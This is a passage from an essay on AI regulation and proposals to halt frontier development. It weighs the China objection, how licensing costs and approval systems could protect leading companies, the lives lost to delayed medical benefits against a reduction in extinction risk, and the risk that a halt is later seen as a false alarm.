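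People who think the companies' claims are hype can't use the strongest form of the China objection, because if nobody can build superintelligence, China can't win a decisive advantage by building it first. The United States might still lose sales or fall behind in ordinary military uses of AI. Those would be real harms, but much smaller than the one Bessent's "We can't pause" brings to mind.

### Protecting the leading companies

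Regulation can also help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million.

Lawfare notes that Amodei has long argued that rules should spare smaller companies away from the frontier, and his five principles would spare them. This protects most start-ups, but the few that could become competitors would have to pay to comply just as they were catching up. Karpf's suspicion that the rules suit Anthropic is therefore reasonable, particularly where they require what Anthropic already does.

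A wait before using new models for research would hold back only the leader if it applied only to models well ahead of anything else available. That would make competition closer, which is good for customers but could leave the leader less time for safety work. The MONITOR Act's approval system is more likely to protect established companies, because every frontier developer would need permission before releasing anything.

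### Delayed benefits

A halt would also delay any good AI might do. Amodei writes in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year halt delayed treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die. About eight billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. The delay could cause far fewer deaths than this, because clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs.

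The people who warn about AI's dangers also promise cures, and both are claims about its capabilities. A critic who dismisses the dangers as hype can't consistently count the cures at full value as a reason not to stop developers. Many of the benefits will come from existing models, and none of the three bills would halt all AI work. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the July petition, believes almost everyone who signed it wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

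### False alarms

If governments stop AI development and nothing terrible happens, people may decide the warnings were false, even if the halt kept them safe. They may then ignore the next warning.

Weather forecasting provides some evidence for this effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of false tornado warnings. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Tornado warnings are frequent and local, so residents can learn how often they are wrong. The comparison is weak because a national halt to AI development might happen only once, but one expensive mistake could be memorable enough to have the same effect.

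A law that halts AI development would require less public trust if a published test triggered the halt and a published standard ended it. People could then see what the regulators knew and judge whether the response made sense. They would have little to judge by if the government ordered a halt because executives were frightened. Some tests for biological weapons have to stay secret, however, and regulators relying on them would have to ask for the same kind of trust that AI companies ask for now.
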